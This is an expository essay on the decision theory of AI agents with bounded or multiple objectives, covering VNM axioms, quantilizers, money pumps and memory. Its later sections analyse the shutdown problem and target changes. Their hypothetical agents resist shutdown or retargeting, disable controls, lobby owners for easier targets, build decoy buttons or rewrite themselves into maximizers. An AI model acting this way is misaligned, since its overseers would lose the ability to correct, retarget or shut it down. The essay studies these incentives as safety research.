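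A less rigid approach ranks plans by a quantile, such as the number of clips that the agent can be 95% sure of making. *Quantile Maximization* provides axioms for such agents, including the special cases that consider only the worst or only the best possible result. Suppose one plan has a 96% chance of making 120 clips and otherwise makes none, while a second plan is certain to make 100. The agent prefers the first plan because it can be 95% sure of making 120 clips. Now suppose a power cut has a 2% chance of stopping whichever plan the agent chooses. The first plan's chance of making 120 clips falls to 94.1%, so the agent can no longer be 95% sure of making any clips with it. The agent can still be 95% sure of making 100 with the second plan, so its preference reverses.

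Averaging the worst cases doesn't prevent such reversals. Conditional value at risk, a common measure in risk-aware reinforcement learning, is the average result in the worst α of cases. With α at 5%, a plan that makes 100 clips with probability 99% and none otherwise averages 80 in the worst cases, so it beats a plan that makes 60 for certain. If a power cut has a 4% chance of stopping either plan, the risky plan's average falls to 0.8 and the safe plan's to 12, so the safe plan wins.

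### Strict priority between objectives

An agent may rank plans by safety and consider paperclips only when two plans are equally safe. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy all the VNM axioms except continuity, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single one (restated in Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2025). The agent compares two lotteries by the expected value of the first utility on the list, uses the second only to break ties, and so on. Preferences determine the lower utilities less tightly than they determine a VNM utility. If safety comes first, for example, the designer can add any multiple of the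 safety score to the clips score without changing any preference, because the clips score matters only when expected safety is equal.

Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition that leads to a list of two utilities: one outcome, such as a fatal accident, is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that risk. This violates continuity, as does the shopper's refusal to accept any risk of a crash for a cheaper kettle.

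In their example, an agent moves through a small map in which some steps have a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting point, it gives up a large reward to take a safer route. From another, the routes are equally risky, so it takes the one with the larger reward. To plan this way, the agent must track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues also find that the best policies for such agents keep many useful properties of ordinary reward maximization, unlike policies for agents with limits on expected values. The delivery example shows one difference. An agent that puts safety strictly first prefers the careful plan whether or not the delivery is certain, because halving both risks doesn't change which is smaller.

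The price of strict priority is that clips almost never matter. Two real plans will rarely have exactly the same risk of injury, and the agent would cancel the whole order to reduce that risk by one in a trillion. A natural remedy is to ignore small differences in risk, and some algorithms for lexicographic agents do allow each objective a certain slack. But this can break transitivity. Suppose the agent ignores differences in risk below 1 percentage point and has three plans:

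| Plan | Clips | Risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 0% |
| Medium | 200 | 0.6% |
| Fast | 300 | 1.2% |

The agent prefers fast to medium and medium to slow because the risks in each pair are close enough to ignore. But it prefers slow to fast because their risks differ by 1.2 points, which is too much to ignore.

### Objectives left uncompared

An agent can also decline to trade its objectives off against each other. Suppose it ranks plan A at least as high as plan B only if A's average is at least as good on every objective. It then cannot rank 100 clips for $20 against 120 clips for $30. This rule violates completeness, the axiom Aumann dropped, but still satisfies transitivity and independence.

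Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the smaller order once the price dropped to $19. But it has no exchange rate between clips and dollars, so it still can't rank 100 clips for $19 against 120 for $30. The philosopher Gustafsson calls this lack of ranking a preferential gap in *Money-Pump Arguments*, his defense of expected utility theory. He distinguishes it from indifference by checking whether a small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer that option.

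Simon doubted that people have exchange rates between things like salary and climate. Gustafsson replies that an agent has complete preferences if it has a method for ranking any two options when it compares them, even if it doesn't store a ranking of every pair. A calculator similarly can produce any sum on request without storing them all. That makes completeness feasible for a limited mind, although the method still has to use some exchange rate.

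### Stopping early and choosing at random

Simon's searching agent takes the first option that meets its target. Suppose its target is at least 100 clips, it always examines plans in the same order, and it takes the last plan if none meets the target. Its choices then match a fixed ranking, with acceptable plans first, in the order examined, followed by unacceptable plans in reverse order. This ranking is complete and transitive, so adding a plan never makes the agent switch from one old plan to another.

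Independence and continuity are harder to satisfy. If the target applies to a plan's average, independence fails as before. If every choice reflects a strict preference, continuity fails because the ranking has no ties.

A satisficing agent's choices don't match any ranking if its search order depends on the menu. For example, an agent that considers the middle-priced plan first will take it if every plan is acceptable. From plans that cost $20, $30 and $40, it picks the $30 plan. If plans for $5 and $10 are added, it picks the $20 plan, which was already available. Anyone who can add plans to the menu can therefore influence which one the agent picks. A target that changes with the menu causes the same kind of inconsistency.

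Other agents deliberately choose at random. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimization (for example, how often a person would take it). It then ranks the actions by expected return and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger of maximizing with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

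A quantilizer that uses the top 20% is at most five times as likely as the base distribution to take any particular action. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of an action that would crash the market, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 200,000. A maximizer might take that action with certainty. Dima and colleagues argue similarly for choosing at random among adequate actions, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

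A quantilizer ranks actions by expected return, so its preferences can satisfy all four axioms, but it doesn't always choose the action it ranks highest. Suppose ten equally likely plans yield 10, 20 and so on up to 100 clips. A 20% quantilizer picks the plan that yields 90 or the one that yields 100, and averages 95. If somebody adds ten plans that yield nothing, and the base distribution makes all twenty equally likely, the top 20% contains four plans and the average drops to 85. A designer therefore has to choose the base distribution carefully, and accept a lower average in return for the limit on extreme actions.

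### What can a violation cost?

The agent that maximizes its lowest expected level can suffer repeated losses because it violates the axioms. Suppose it has levels of (1, 0), and a trader offers to replace them with a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a fee that reduces both levels by 0.1. The agent accepts because its lowest expected level rises from 0 to 0.4. After the toss, it has 0.9 on one objective and −0.1 on the other. Another toss for the same fee would raise its lowest expected level from −0.1 to 0.3, so it accepts again. After ten tosses, one level is 0 and the other is −1.

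This agent considers each offer on its own. If it knew there would be exactly ten offers, it would see that the last toss makes the earlier ones pointless, and would pay only once. Gustafsson accepts that planning ahead defeats the best-known traps of this kind, which philosophers call money pumps. He therefore requires a convincing money pump to work on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

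One of his solutions is to charge the agent at the start. It works on the agent that ignores small differences in risk, and so prefers fast to medium, medium to slow and slow to fast. Suppose this agent already has the fast plan, and a trader announces three offers, each of which the trader makes only if the agent has refused the ones before:

1. Pay $1, keep the fast plan and hear no more offers.
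2. Swap the fast plan for the medium plan.
3. Swap the fast plan for the slow plan.

The agent reasons backward from the last offer. It would accept the slow plan at that point, because it prefers slow to fast. Refusing the medium plan would therefore leave it with the slow plan, which it likes less, so it would accept the medium plan. Refusing to pay would leave it with the medium plan, and it prefers the fast plan even at a cost of $1. So it pays $1 to keep the fast plan, although it could have kept that plan for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars from an agent with cyclic preferences, provided that small payments don't change those preferences.

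A similar trap works on the agent that likes coin tosses. Suppose it has a free ticket for a toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a trader says he will sell it a second toss afterward for 0.1. The agent knows that it will want the second toss, which will leave it with a lowest expected level of 0.4. The trader then offers to go away if the agent pays him 0.05 now. The agent pays, because that leaves it with 0.45. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept the original toss, worth 0.5.

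### Sticking to the plan

The agent could avoid this trap by deciding before the first toss to accept the result, and then sticking to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It requires the agent to refuse the second toss even though it would have paid for the same toss if it had started with (1, 0).

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice has serious problems. His arguments assume that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, not on what the agent could have had earlier. He calls this assumption decision-tree separability, and most of the dispute about money pumps depends on whether one accepts it.

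Dima and colleagues have built an agent that remembers its plan. After the machine in the earlier example runs badly, the agent aims for 50 clips because it had planned to make 150 if the machine ran well, even though 150 is no longer possible. Remembering the plan keeps the average on target, but the agent then delivers 50 clips when it could have made the 100 that its owner wanted on average.

Another defense is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Getting (1, 0) from a fair toss may be different from getting (1, 0) without one, as in the usual answer to Diamond's objection about fairness. An agent that values having had one fair toss has no reason to buy a second. Gustafsson points out that if any difference can count, every sequence of choices becomes consistent with the axioms. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Having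 had a fair toss may meet that standard when two people both want a prize, but it probably doesn't when the toss is between clips and money.

Violating continuity seems to be less harmful in this sense. Gustafsson claims to have convincing money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. The case against strict priority therefore depends mainly on the extreme choices it leads to.

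### Can a trader exploit incomplete preferences?

An agent with a preferential gap may lose money by accident. Suppose it has a plan for 100 clips at $20. It swaps this for 120 clips at $30, which it considers no worse, and then swaps that for 100 clips at $21. Neither swap violates its preferences, but it now pays $1 more for the same 100 clips. The agent isn't forced to make either swap, so a trader offering them can't count on a profit. A cautious agent could also refuse the first swap, since it might lead to something worse than the agent already has and can't lead to anything it prefers.

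Gustafsson turns this caution against the agent. Suppose that it has the plan for 100 clips at $20 and knows that a trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

| Offer | Result if the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 clips for $21 |
| 2 | 100 clips for $22 |
| 3 | 120 clips for $30 |
| 4 | 120 clips for $31 |

If the agent reached offer 4, it might accept or keep its original plan, because it can't rank the two. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it paying $31 for 120 clips instead of $30, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to offer 3. A cautious agent would accept offer 3, so at offer 2 it would be choosing between 100 clips for $22 and 120 for $30, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could then leave it paying $22 for 100 clips instead of $21, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to offer 1. So it accepts offer 1 and loses $1 that it could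 have kept.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replies that money-pump arguments aren't theorems. The VNM theorem follows from its axioms by mathematics alone, but a money-pump argument also relies on substantive assumptions about how a rational agent chooses, and these may be false. He thinks the argument for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false.

Petersen argues in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid exploitation if it chooses among whole plans. In the example, the agent compares all the possible final results before the first offer. It rules out paying $21 or $22 for 100 clips, because it can get them for $20, and paying $31 for 120 clips, because it can get them for $30. It then follows a plan that leads to one of the two remaining results. At offer 4, it refuses to pay $31 because it could have paid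 $30 earlier. This violates decision-tree separability, but the agent never loses money for nothing.

A commenter on Petersen's post suggests that such an agent only appears to have incomplete preferences, because once it has picked a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that favors that plan. Petersen answers that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference, since an agent that can't rank two results may pick one today and the other tomorrow. He also argues that if the agent knows which options it may face, the set of results it is willing to accept doesn't shrink as it makes more choices.

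The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal to make AI agents easy to switch off. He wants an agent to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. The commenter fears that once an agent has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button, it would protect that plan. Petersen agrees that a lack of preference isn't enough to prevent this, but says Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the agent chooses.

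Other rules let an agent use complete rankings without committing to one of them. Under prospectism, proposed by Caspar Hare, an agent with no exchange rate between clips and dollars considers every rate consistent with its preferences, and may choose any option that has the highest expected utility at one of those rates. It could then use one rate to give up its original plan and another to buy it back for $1 more. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) proposes a refinement that considers the whole set of possible rankings together, and claims that it avoids this kind of money pump.

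### Must capable agents satisfy the axioms?

Even a successful money pump may be weak evidence about how real agents will behave. Gustafsson aims to show that certain preferences are irrational, and he considers it irrelevant whether anyone will ever meet a trader who could exploit them. Thornley notes that people in AI safety make a different claim, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. That claim depends heavily on how often such traders appear and whether an agent can recognize the trap or refuse to trade.

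*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, a post on LessWrong, expresses doubt that all capable minds must converge on maximizing a fixed utility function. Its main example is an economy, which gets better at achieving things but has no fixed utility function. Suppose half of a town's money belongs to people who worry about floods. If a flood is impossible, they have as much influence over what the town builds as everybody else combined. If a flood becomes possible, they spend most of their money on sandbags and have less influence, even if the town stays dry. The town's preferences about dry years therefore depend on the chance of a flood, which violates independence.

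The post's author offers this only as a possible example, because they don't know of a mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from thieves or invading armies. But they don't know of one for how a VNM agent would keep new goals from taking over parts of its mind, either. They also suggest that the theory may partly make itself true, because people and AI systems that think a rational agent maximizes expected utility may try to do so and get better at it. Those with another model of rationality might get better at following that model instead.

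One commenter gives a reason to expect pressure toward single-minded maximization. Other things being equal, an agent that cares only about the distant future will have more effect on it than an agent that also cares about something else, such as keeping humans in control. The reply is that single-minded agents may do best by creating agents unlike themselves. For example, a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might need results from many others, and might use the fewest resources by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general and need little supervision.

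## What happens over many decisions, and when the targets change?

Over a series of decisions, an agent with diminishing returns on its total progress toward each objective must remember what it has already achieved, and it shifts its effort toward whichever objective lags. It can still satisfy the VNM axioms. But having limited targets doesn't make it willing to accept new ones, because it judges any change to them by its current targets.

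### Why the agent needs a memory

The workshop agent values clips at 1 − exp(−x), where x is the number of batches of 25. The first batch adds 0.632 to its utility, the second 0.233, the third 0.086 and the fourth 0.031. These gains shrink even though every batch takes the same work and contains the same clips, so a fixed reward per batch cannot reproduce them.

With exponential utilities, the agent doesn't have to remember much. Suppose it has reached a total of xᵢ on objective i and might gain a further gᵢ. The utility of that objective would then be

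wᵢ(1 − exp(−xᵢ − gᵢ)) = wᵢ(1 − exp(−xᵢ)) + wᵢexp(−xᵢ)(1 − exp(−gᵢ)).

The first term on the right is already fixed. The second is what a fresh agent would get from a gain of gᵢ if objective i's weight were wᵢexp(−xᵢ). The remaining problem is therefore the original one with new weights, and the agent needs to store only one number per objective.

An agent that started with equal weights of 1 and now has totals of (3, 0) gives the first objective a weight of 0.05 and the second a weight of 1. Another level on the second is worth 20 times as much as another level on the first, so if both are equally easy to raise, the agent works on the second until the totals are level.

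With the squared penalty −w(x − t)², past gains change the targets for further gains but not the weights. An agent at level 3 with a set point of 4 has the same preferences about further gains as an agent at level 0 with a set point of 1. If the two objectives have equal weights, both set points are 4 and the totals are (3, 0), the next level on the second objective is worth 7 times as much as the next level on the first.

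An agent without this memory does worse. For example, suppose an agent can raise one of two equally weighted objectives by one level a day for six days. Alternating gives totals of (3, 3) and a utility of 1.90. An agent that sees the same situation every morning and has no record of earlier days can't alternate. It gets 1.00 if it always picks the same objective, and averages 1.80 if it tosses a coin each morning.

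### When fixed rewards are enough

Under the VNM axioms alone, the reward for each step can be the change in utility, but it may then depend on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to prevent this. Under this axiom, putting a step t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

An agent with two exponential objectives breaks this axiom. Suppose clips and safety have equal weights, future A raises clips by one level, and future B raises safety by one level. A fresh agent is indifferent between A and B, so the strength of its preference is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. But after a step that raises clips by three levels, the agent prefers B by 0.60.

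Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent dislikes variation in its total reward. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and then it chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its dislike of variation is strong enough, it should choose the opposite of the first reward, so it has to remember what the first reward was. An agent with a set point of 1 for its total reward has the same problem.

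A single exponential objective comes closer to having fixed rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, study agents whose preferences between futures don't depend on the past, a condition they call memorylessness. They prove that a VNM agent meets this condition exactly when the utility of a step t followed by a future τ has the form

r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

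where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. For one exponential objective, a step that gains g has the reward 1 − exp(−g) and the multiplier exp(−g). A plain sum of rewards requires a multiplier of 1 at every step, and therefore a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. With two objectives, a step that raises only one of them would need a separate multiplier for each, so the formula no longer fits.

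Shakerinava and colleagues later extended the theorem to agents that give some objectives strict priority. In this version, each step has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the single multiplier.

A designer can restore fixed rewards by including the totals in the agent's description of its current situation. "Making a fourth batch" is then a different step from "making a first batch", with a reward of 0.031 instead of 0.632. The rewards for four batches add up to 0.982, the utility of 100 clips. This agent meets the strictest condition in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, under which only the first and last situations matter.

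Subramani and colleagues show that applying a function to total rewards before averaging can express every ranking of policies that comes from scoring complete histories, provided the function can be anything. Their proof chooses the rewards so that no two histories have the same total, so the total identifies the history. Such a function can be very irregular, and they regard arbitrary scores for histories as generally intractable to optimise. The result covers only policies that look at the current situation alone, so it doesn't show how much an agent would gain by remembering.

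### Objectives that discount the future differently

Memory also matters when objectives have different discount rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with work and play. Each day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay. Each day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% of its value with each day of delay.

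| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and work from tomorrow. If it starts afresh the next morning, it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that no agent can avoid this in general if it ignores the past, meets the VNM axioms, keeps to its plans, and is indifferent between options that score equally on every objective. He solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing one more day before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

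The exponential agent follows the same rule, with exp(−gain) as the discount factor. Pitis allows discount factors to depend on the action, so his theorem covers this case too. Storing one number per objective takes far less memory than storing the past. With a choice of two actions each day, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 days, but the agent needs only two numbers.

### Needs that return

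Running totals suit an order for paperclips, because clips made on Monday are still there on Friday, but they don't suit food. Suppose a normal day's food counts as 1 and utility is 1 − exp(−x), where x is the week's total. Eating seven days' food on Monday and nothing afterward then scores 0.999, the same as eating normally all week. Applying the formula to each day separately and adding the scores gives 4.42 for eating normally and 1.00 for eating everything on Monday.

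Both methods satisfy the VNM axioms, because the outcome can include a record of what the agent ate each day. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* calls such recurring needs rate-limited. A person's appetite for novelty, for instance, may be satisfied today and return tomorrow.

The agent has to know in advance that a need will return. If the designer resets its weights every midnight, then on Monday evening the agent still values Tuesday's food by Monday's weights. After three levels of food, it would give up all of Tuesday's food for anything worth more than 0.03, although on Tuesday it would value that food at 0.63. An agent that adds up daily scores doesn't make this mistake, because on Monday it gives Tuesday's food full weight.

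An agent scored daily can increase its total without limit by running for more days, even if each day's score has a ceiling. Ceilings were meant to prevent this kind of unlimited gain. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, the total can't exceed 100 times the daily ceiling.

The designer also has to decide over what period the agent should balance its needs. Pihlakas describes an agent that keeps food and drink as equal as possible at every moment. It runs back and forth between the two sources and gets too little of both. Say the sources are an hour's walk apart and the agent collects one unit for each hour it spends at either. In a 12-hour day, switching after each hour of collecting gives it 3 units of each. Switching once gives it 5.5 units of each, but it goes 6.5 hours before its first drink.

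Scoring longer periods reduces the walking but allows longer gaps. Fixed boundaries allow even longer gaps, since an agent scored by the calendar day could eat early on Monday and late on Tuesday, almost 48 hours apart. A level that runs down continuously, like the body's store of water, has no boundaries to exploit. The agent can then weigh the harm of each hour's thirst against the time lost to walking and decide when to switch.

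Pihlakas warns that an objective that can't be met could take up all of an agent's attention because it always lags furthest behind, so the agent must sometimes give up on it. A VNM agent doesn't spend effort on something it knows is hopeless, but the exponential makes it pursue very unlikely gains. At level −10, an objective's weight is about 22,000 times its original value. A 1 in 10,000 chance of raising it by one level is then worth 1.39, more than twice as much as a guaranteed one-level gain on an objective at zero. A floor prevents this once the objective has fallen well below the floor.

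### Would the agent accept a new target?

The utility function already describes the return of a need, but it may not describe a new instruction from the owner. Pihlakas argues that agents with set points readily accept changes to their targets because they expect them. They therefore have little reason to plan far ahead, and once they have met their needs, they have no strong incentive to prevent new ones. He adds that an objective such as "be agreeable" would discourage resistance, but he lists changing targets as an open problem whose details still need work and testing.

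Changing the targets is a problem because an agent compares futures using its current utility function. Suppose the agent with a set point of 100 clips and a weight of 0.01 has already made 100 clips, and its owner plans to raise the set point to 200. If the agent allows the change, it expects to end up with 200 clips, which scores −100 under its current function. If it keeps the old set point, it scores 0 because it has already reached its target. The agent therefore prefers to prevent the change, unless doing so would lower its score on its other objectives by more than 100.

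Bounding the penalty limits how much the agent will sacrifice to resist a change to its target. If the penalty stops growing 20 clips from the set point, the agent loses only 4 units of utility by accepting the change. It still resists if it would lose less by doing so.

An agent with the exponential utility, by contrast, would slightly welcome an order for 200 clips but would resist a cut to 25, which would lower the clips term from 0.982 to 0.632.

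No choice of utility for the number of clips solves this. Suppose the owner can redirect the agent to finish with 50, 100 or 150 clips, but the agent can disable the controls without losing any utility and pick any of the three numbers itself. Obeying can't leave it better off than disabling the controls, because it could have picked the same number anyway. It is indifferent only when the owner chooses its favorite. To be indifferent in all three cases, it would have to value 50, 100 and 150 clips equally, and then it would have no reason to make one of these numbers rather than another.

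The designer could instead give a higher score to any result that the agent reaches under the owner's direction. The agent would then obey every instruction, but it would also have a reason to provoke instructions when the owner had none to give.

### The shutdown button

Switching the agent off is an extreme change of target. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such agents are hard to design.

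The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. Under six conditions, the agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause the press if it prefers to shut down. A VNM agent with a fixed utility function meets four of the conditions, which concern how it ranks lotteries. The other two are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it interferes with the button.

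Suppose the workshop agent has made 25 clips and faces a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it makes the other 75. Reducing that chance to 1% raises its expected utility by about 0.031. With $30 of its budget left, it would spend up to $4.90 on this reduction. After 100 clips, one more batch would add only 0.012 to its utility, so it would spend much less to protect its chance of making that batch.

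If an agent adds up daily scores and days after shutdown score zero, adding a constant to the scoring function can change whether it prefers to keep running. With 1 − exp(−x), each extra day at a positive level raises the total, so the agent prefers to keep running. Rolf's −exp(−x) lacks the constant 1 and is always negative, so each extra day lowers the total and the agent prefers to shut down.

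Thornley's second theorem shows why indifference to the button is rare. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the menu. If it is indifferent between two futures, then anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

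A flat ceiling helps here. If the agent wants three facts and doesn't care about more, it can be indifferent in 12 of the 36 pairs. If one fact is enough, it can be indifferent in 26, and in each of the other 10, one run finds a fact and the other finds none. Thornley notes that making an agent less discriminating can make it less useful, but this loss is small when the owner needs only one fact. The exponential utility has no flat part, so it doesn't have this benefit.

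The third theorem is about patience. Thornley considers an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If the agent doesn't care whether it has a day without discoveries before shutdown, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. Expecting targets to change, as Pihlakas proposes, doesn't make an agent impatient, and it might give the agent more reason to prepare.

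### What would make the agent accept a change?

Pihlakas's claim holds if changing the target affects nothing that the agent still values. An agent that cares only about delivering 100 clips by Friday loses nothing if its owner gives it a new target on Saturday. If it also cares about Saturday's spending or safety, it will judge the new target by its effects on them.

It also helps to assume that the agent is trying to meet a need it doesn't fully know, because it can then treat a new instruction as evidence about that need. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the owner needs 200 clips, making 200 serves its existing goal better than stopping at 100, so its utility function doesn't have to change. It will still resist an instruction when it is confident that the owner has made a mistake.

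The designer could also score the agent by its current target. The outcome then includes the owner's instruction, and the agent is willing to make 150 clips when the target is 150. But it also gains by talking the owner into an easier target. If it has already made 100 clips, it avoids a penalty of 25 by keeping the target from rising to 150. This incentive remains unless the agent cannot influence its target or objects to doing so.

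An aversion to interfering is easier to combine with bounded objectives. The workshop agent's utility lies between 0 and 6 as long as no level falls below zero, so a penalty of more than 6 for interfering outweighs anything it could gain. If clips had no ceiling, no finite penalty would be enough. Thornley worries that an agent might override a trained aversion when it discovers a chance to achieve its goals far more fully than before. A ceiling addresses that worry if training actually produces one.

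It doesn't answer his other worry, that the agent may learn too narrow an idea of interference. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or get another agent to block it. Nobody yet knows how to check that an aversion covers all such methods.

Armstrong proposes, in work Thornley discusses, adding a correcting term that keeps the agent indifferent to the button. In the workshop, the term would add 0.35 if someone switched the agent off after the first batch, to make up for the clips it would otherwise have made, and 0.12 if they did so after the second. Thornley says such agents violate the condition that preferences not depend on the available options, and reports that earlier work found several ways in which they are still unsafe to shut down.

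An impatient agent would put up less resistance to changes far in the future. Pitis gives an example in which the agent gradually comes to value play only as an occasional break, and a rule slowly shifts control from its earlier preferences to its later ones. At one setting of the rule, the agent plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the agent's first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, only 3% less than the best plan's 3.200, because those preferences discount later days so heavily. But the same discounting makes an agent less useful for long projects, and it does little to reduce the agent's resistance when the owner wants to change the target today.

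## Does such an agent stop when it has done enough?

An agent with bounded objectives stops working when the next small gain would set back its other objectives by more than the gain is worth. The bound itself doesn't stop the agent, because the agent still maximizes its utility and can nearly always become slightly surer that it has reached the bound.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the example of an agent that keeps recounting its 100 paperclips. Stuart Armstrong had already described an agent with bounded utility obsessively counting its clips in his 2011 LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. *Exponentially diminishing returns and conjunctive goals* answers that rechecking has diminishing returns. This is true but incomplete, because returns can shrink forever without reaching zero, so the agent stops only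 if checking also has a downside.

### How many times does it check?

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if it has made exactly 100 clips and 0 otherwise. After its first count, there is a 1% chance that the number is wrong. Each check corrects nine errors out of ten, so it divides that chance by ten. Each check also uses electricity and delays other work, which lowers the utility from the agent's other objectives by 0.0005.

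| Check | Chance of error afterward | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.00009 |

The agent checks twice and stops, because a third check would gain less than the penalty of 0.0005 per check. If the penalty is only 0.000000001, the agent checks seven times. The seventh check gains 0.000000009, and the eighth would gain 0.0000000009. If there is no penalty, the agent never stops.

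The ceiling does limit how much the agent will sacrifice. The clips are worth at most 1, so all the checks together can add at most 0.01, and the agent won't give up more than that in other objectives to carry them out. A heavier weight on the clips raises both this limit and the number of checks. Multiplying the weight by 1,000 adds three checks and raises the limit to 10. If the clips have strict priority, no loss in the other objectives can stop the agent.

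Pihlakas sees the same danger in safety objectives. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he warns that an AI with an excessively strong safety constraint might spend the universe's resources on verifying that it is safe. He proposes diminishing returns for safety checks too. Diminishing returns would help only if the agent can trade some safety for other things.

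### Where the cost of a check comes from

The workshop agent values its remaining money at 1 − exp(−x), where x counts levels of $10 each. Spending 10 cents on a check lowers its utility by about 0.0005 when it has $30 left, and by about 0.000000001 when it has $161 left. The poorer agent therefore checks twice and the richer one seven times.

Seven checks cost only 70 cents, but the difference grows if the agent can buy something better. If a perfect counting machine would remove the whole 1% chance of error, the agent with $30 would pay up to $1.83 for it, and the agent with $161 would pay about $115. Diminishing returns on money help to keep the agent moderate while it is poor, but they also mean that spending matters very little to it once it is rich. Skill has a similar effect, because a faster agent uses fewer resources on each check.

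Repeating one kind of check may also stop helping while the agent still has reasons to check. If its camera is faulty, counting again with the same camera won't reveal the fault. The agent then has a reason to buy a second camera or ask somebody else to count.

Set points reduce the value of checking because small misses matter little. With a weight of 0.01 on the squared error, a 1% chance of being one clip off lowers expected utility by only 0.0001. Even a perfect check would raise it by less than 0.0005, so the agent doesn't check. This supports Pihlakas's claim that an agent that has met its set points is "content to remain idle", but only when checking itself lowers utility. If it doesn't, the set-point agent also keeps checking.

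### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Armstrong's main argument in 2011 was about a satisficer that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. In his example, utility is the number of clips and the threshold is 9. The agent reaches the threshold once it is 90% sure that it has made ten clips, so it doesn't need to make more or recount them.

The trouble starts if the agent can rewrite its own code. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. If U is the number of clips, then

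E(U if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U if a satisficer of U exists).

Armstrong argued that a satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold can reach it just as well by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self, unless others punish agents for being maximizers. This may be the simpler route for an agent that can easily modify itself. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very good way to forbid such moves.

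As several commenters pointed out, the inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. If the original plan also reaches the threshold, both options are good enough, and the agent needs some other rule to choose between them.

A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can meet her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. Sally, whose threshold is 9 clips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 clips, and if she refuses them, he offers her 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5 clips on average. Becoming a maximizer would raise that average to 9, because she would wait for the 10, so she rewrites herself before the toss.

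Resolute choice would also solve Sally's problem. If she decided in advance to refuse the 9 clips, her plan would average 9 without any rewriting. Here she would choose exactly as a maximizer does, but when several plans reach the threshold, she could still use her own rule to choose among them.

Capping the utility of each outcome at 9 clips also removes her reason to change. Nine clips and ten are then equally good, and she averages 8.5 whether she rewrites herself or not. Another commenter illustrated the difference with a gamble that has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips. Its average is 10 clips, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts it. An agent with the cap values it at almost nothing and much prefers 9 clips for certain. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to agents with a target for the average, which also violate independence, but not to agents with a capped utility, which are already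 maximizers.

### Handing the work to a tireless copy

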